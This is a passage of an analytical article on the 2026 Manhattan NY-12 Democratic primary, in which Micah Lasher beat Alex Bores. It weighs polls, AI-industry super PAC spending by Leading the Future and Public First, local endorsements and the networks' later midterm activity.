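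The Guardian's *New York City House primary emerges as key battleground* also used the phrase "AI civil war" in its headline. Nichols, writing in The Nation, rejected the idea of a family feud and argued that the deeper conflict was over whether to regulate AI at all. He also mentioned that Lasher had his own AI agenda. Three days after the vote, Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) still framed the race as a rivalry between the companies, and its headline added that the winner had told both "to get lost".

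### Whether the attention made him better known

People on both sides of the race thought the attacks on Bores had made him better known. Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist who supported Lasher, told Politico in May that Bores was "more well-known in the district than he has ever been", and joked that he had wondered whether the group attacking Bores was working with him. Lis Smith, who ran Pete Buttigieg's 2020 presidential campaign, said that Bores had been almost unknown outside political circles and that the publicity was "a gift". After the primary, WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report from NPR, concluded that the ads, mailers and texts had mainly raised his profile. NPR discloses that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.

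These are informed impressions. They don't measure how many voters knew Bores's name before and after the attack, or separate the effect of news coverage from that of the ads. Nguyen offered a stronger clue by noting that Bores was already a leading candidate when his own campaign bought its first ad on May 11. But Public First's affiliate had been advertising for him since February. In May, super PACs supporting him placed about $2 million in television ads, compared with $350,000 booked by Think Big, according to Politico's count from an ad tracker. By then, much of what voters saw about him on television was supportive.

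Nguyen reported that the campaign's internal polling found more support for Bores among people who had seen criticism of him. Even if the poll was accurate, the attacks may not have caused the difference. Both sides were trying to reach likely Democratic voters, so people who saw the attacks had probably also seen the ads praising him.

Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google and Facebook, said in Politico Magazine in March that being named as a target had helped Bores stand out from the other candidates. But he said the attention would still be a net negative if Leading the Future spent $2 million on ads against Bores and he lost.

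## The primary result and what explains it

Micah Lasher beat Alex Bores by 4,303 votes in the final count, with 41,940 (38.9%) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9%) out of nearly 108,000. Jack Schlossberg came third with 10.9%, ahead of Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher, with 7.2% and George Conway with 6.1%. Lasher's and Bores's shares had barely changed since election night, when PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* reported them as 39.0% and 35.0%.

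Lasher easily won the Upper West Side, which he represented in the Assembly. On the Upper East Side, Bores's home ground, Lasher also won many precincts that had looked likely to go to Bores. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district, including Kips Bay, Hudson Yards and Midtown.

### The polls

The earliest known public poll of the race dates from February 2026, eleven weeks after Leading the Future named Bores as its target. Several later polls came from groups with a stake in the result. The table gives percentages, and a dash means the sponsor or figure is not known.

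| Dates, 2026 | Pollster | Sponsor | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | – | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 | 33 |
| February 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| February 25–March 2 | GQR | Conway's campaign | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| February 26–27 | Public Policy Polling | DREAM NYC, which supported Bores | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
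| March 9–13 | Hart Research | – | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 31 |
| April 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | – | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 | 23 |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | – | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 28 |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | – | 20 | 16 | 17 | 9 | 28 |
| May 12–14 | GQR | – | 26 | 23 | 14 | 17 | – |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College | PIX11 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |
| Released June 11 | Siena, voters aged 50 and over only | AARP | 21 | 32 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
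| **June 23** | **Result** | | **34.9** | **38.9** | **10.9** | **6.1** | |

The late February polls put Bores's support between 11% and 20%. The 20% came from a group supporting him, according to Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*. Leading the Future's own poll, reported in West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*, had him at 11%, as did GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026). GQR told voters nothing about the candidates before asking for their choice, so City & State's *Heard Around Town* (2026) judged that the GQR poll mostly measured name recognition. That would explain why Schlossberg, a Kennedy, was ahead.

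By May the contest was mainly between Bores and Lasher. Jewish Insider (2026) reported that Emerson College Polling had Lasher two points ahead, while other recent public and internal polls gave Bores a narrow lead. All of these gaps were within the margin of error. A June poll, covered in PoliticsNY's *NY-12* (2026), had Lasher 11 points ahead but surveyed only voters aged 50 and over. Rogelberg wrote after the primary that Lasher had been expected to win, which fits the June poll better than the May ones. Lasher won by four points overall, so Bores probably did better among younger voters than among older ones.

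### Whether the ads beat Bores

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million to defeat Bores, and he lost to Lasher. The race was close enough for the ads to have made the difference. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. The timing also fits an effect from the ads, because most of the attack money was spent in the last weeks, when the race may have moved slightly toward Lasher. Lasher was somewhere between four points behind and two points ahead in mid-May, and he won by four.

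A shift that small could easily be polling error, though. Bores's share rose from about 20% to 35% while the heaviest attacks were running. Previously undecided voters probably account for much of that rise, and he might have gained more of them without the ads. But the attacks did not drive away enough of his existing supporters to show up in the polls.

The ads for Bores also make the effect of the attacks hard to measure, because they ran in the same weeks and his supporters spent more than twice as much as his opponents. The attacks could have cost him votes even if AI money as a whole gained him some. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to interview the same voters before and after they saw the ads, or send mailers to randomly chosen households and compare their votes with their neighbors' votes. Neither network appears to have published such a test.

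### Whether the ads made him a contender

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the attack helped Bores. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress.

The second number is right, but no known public poll from before the attack confirms the first. The only known poll with Bores in single digits is from early February, when Leading the Future had been attacking him for eleven weeks and the press had covered the fight widely. If he was still at 9% then, the attack alone had not yet made him a contender. Public First's affiliate began advertising for him later that month.

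Lasher's rise is also a problem for Calvin's argument. The poll that had Bores at 9% had Lasher at 8%. Between then and the primary, Bores gained 26 points and Lasher gained 31, although Leading the Future never attacked Lasher. Pollsters that surveyed the race twice also found both men rising. Hart had Bores up two points and Lasher up six between March and May, and GQR had Bores up 15 and Lasher up 12 over a slightly longer period. Both were state legislators whom few voters knew at the start, and both gained as the primary approached and Schlossberg lost support.

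Calvin's case is stronger if the "backlash" includes the money spent supporting Bores. Public First existed to support candidates whom Leading the Future might scare off, so its $15 million might have gone elsewhere if nobody had attacked him. If so, the attack helped Bores by bringing in wealthy allies rather than by angering voters. Evidence for this would include internal documents or interviews about how Public First chose the race, and a poll from autumn 2025 showing his initial support.

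Calvin also pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and took this as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. When Axios asked about the result, co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". But the group had another reason to keep quiet, because the winner had supported the same AI law.

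### Whether local politics decided it

Lasher had worked for Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and both backed him. So did Governor Kathy Hochul, who stood beside him on election night. Two candidates who dropped out, Erik Bottcher and Liam Elkind, also endorsed him. Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher. Outside spending on the race, including Bloomberg's money, totaled more than $39 million, according to federal records cited in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026).

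Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) emphasized local reasons for the result. Lasher presented himself as the most experienced candidate. The district has the country's largest Jewish constituency, and many of its Jewish voters share the liberal Zionist views he expressed in the campaign. But the main candidates largely agreed on Israel, so it is unclear how many votes the issue changed.

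Bores also had local support. Carolyn Maloney, who represented the Upper East Side in Congress for decades, endorsed him, as did the state AFL-CIO, the city's main teachers' union, and District Council 37, the city's largest municipal union. Jewish Insider noted in May that Lasher's endorsements had not automatically brought him wide support in the party.

A retiring member's endorsement was not enough to win a nearby open seat on the same night. Nydia Velázquez, who was leaving New York's 7th District, had endorsed Antonio Reynoso, but he lost badly to Claire Valdez, whom Mayor Zohran Mamdani had backed. Mamdani stayed neutral in NY-12, and Nadler's endorsement may have counted for more there because no equally popular politician backed a rival candidate.

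Money does not explain the order in which the candidates finished well either. AI-linked groups spent nearly twice as much for Bores as Bloomberg gave to help Lasher. By June 3, Lasher's own campaign had raised $2.6 million, less than the Bores, Schlossberg and Conway campaigns. Conway had raised the most, $6.6 million, but finished fifth.

National polling suggests that most voters were thinking about something other than AI, as we would expect if local politics decided the race. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, Rogelberg reported, though it had risen more than any other issue. In a March NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so people can dislike AI without voting on it.

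Evidence from the district itself is more limited. AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, found that 88% of NY-12 voters aged 50 and over called the cost of living in the city a serious problem, and 83% said the same about housing. When AARP asked what the next representative should prioritize, the top answers were Social Security, the cost of living and health care costs. But AI was not among the choices, so the poll doesn't show how it would have ranked.

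Leading the Future's ads could have worked even if hardly anyone voted on AI, because its best-known attack was about immigration enforcement. A survey asking NY-12 voters why they chose as they did would help explain the result, especially if it covered Upper East Side voters who picked Lasher over their own Assembly member. Without one, local politics is the most plausible main explanation, because Lasher's advantages were strong where he won and no theory about AI money explains his rise. But the margin was only four points, so a smaller factor could still have tipped the result.

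### Lasher's record on AI

Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios. The moratorium goes further than Bores's data center plank, which was about who would pay for electricity and grid upgrades. Bores had done much more of the work on AI law, but the two would likely have cast similar votes in Congress.

In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He owed neither network anything, since neither had spent significant money to elect him. He won the general election in November and takes office in January 2027.

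Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the candidate who won the primary also supports AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had also missed its goal of being able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

### Whether the attack deterred anyone

Kovacevich argued that groups like these spend partly to help friends and hurt opponents, and partly to send "a signal to other politicians". He said Leading the Future was signaling that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First was signaling that such a person can count on help. If he is right, the number of legislators who change their behavior matters more than who won the Manhattan primary.

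Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, is the clearest case of a politician who was not deterred. The White House pressed him earlier in 2026 to drop an AI transparency bill. He responded by campaigning against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and he won his state Senate primary on the same day as New York's primary. Afterwards he told Axios he would keep working on AI. Andrew Gounardes, Bores's partner on the RAISE Act, likewise introduced a bill to strengthen the act in May 2026, while the ads against Bores were running.

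Both men had committed themselves to the issue before Bores lost, so their behavior is weak evidence of how others reacted to his defeat. Deterrence is also hard to observe, because the people deterred never introduce a bill or never run. Comparing the number of AI safety bills in the 2027 state sessions with earlier years would provide better evidence, particularly in states where Leading the Future has been active. Interviews with legislators who had considered a bill and dropped it would be even better.

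Bores kept arguing that the attack had failed. In October, while still a member of the Assembly, he told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### Leading the Future after June

The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million on the Bores race, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future spent about $27.4 million of the total, 30% of it against Bores. These figures imply that Public First spent more than half of its primary money supporting him.

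Leading the Future ended the second quarter with $31.5 million in its main account. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios the money would help it build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". It then spent cautiously. By October 26 it had put $7.4 million into general election races, and only 5% of the two networks' direct spending over the whole cycle had gone to contested ones.

Sledge suggested that the New York primary had pushed the industry out of public view. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That hostility is a plausible reason for caution, but a group like Leading the Future also has a reason to prefer safe seats regardless of public opinion. Kovacevich noted that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always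 win, and a member of Congress who is certain to return can be useful to the industry. The network had also backed such candidates before June, but after the primary it did not again spend heavily to defeat a candidate.

Leading the Future's candidate lost in the competitive general election race where it spent the most. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races also lost, so a bad year for Republicans may explain much of Graham's defeat.

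The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.
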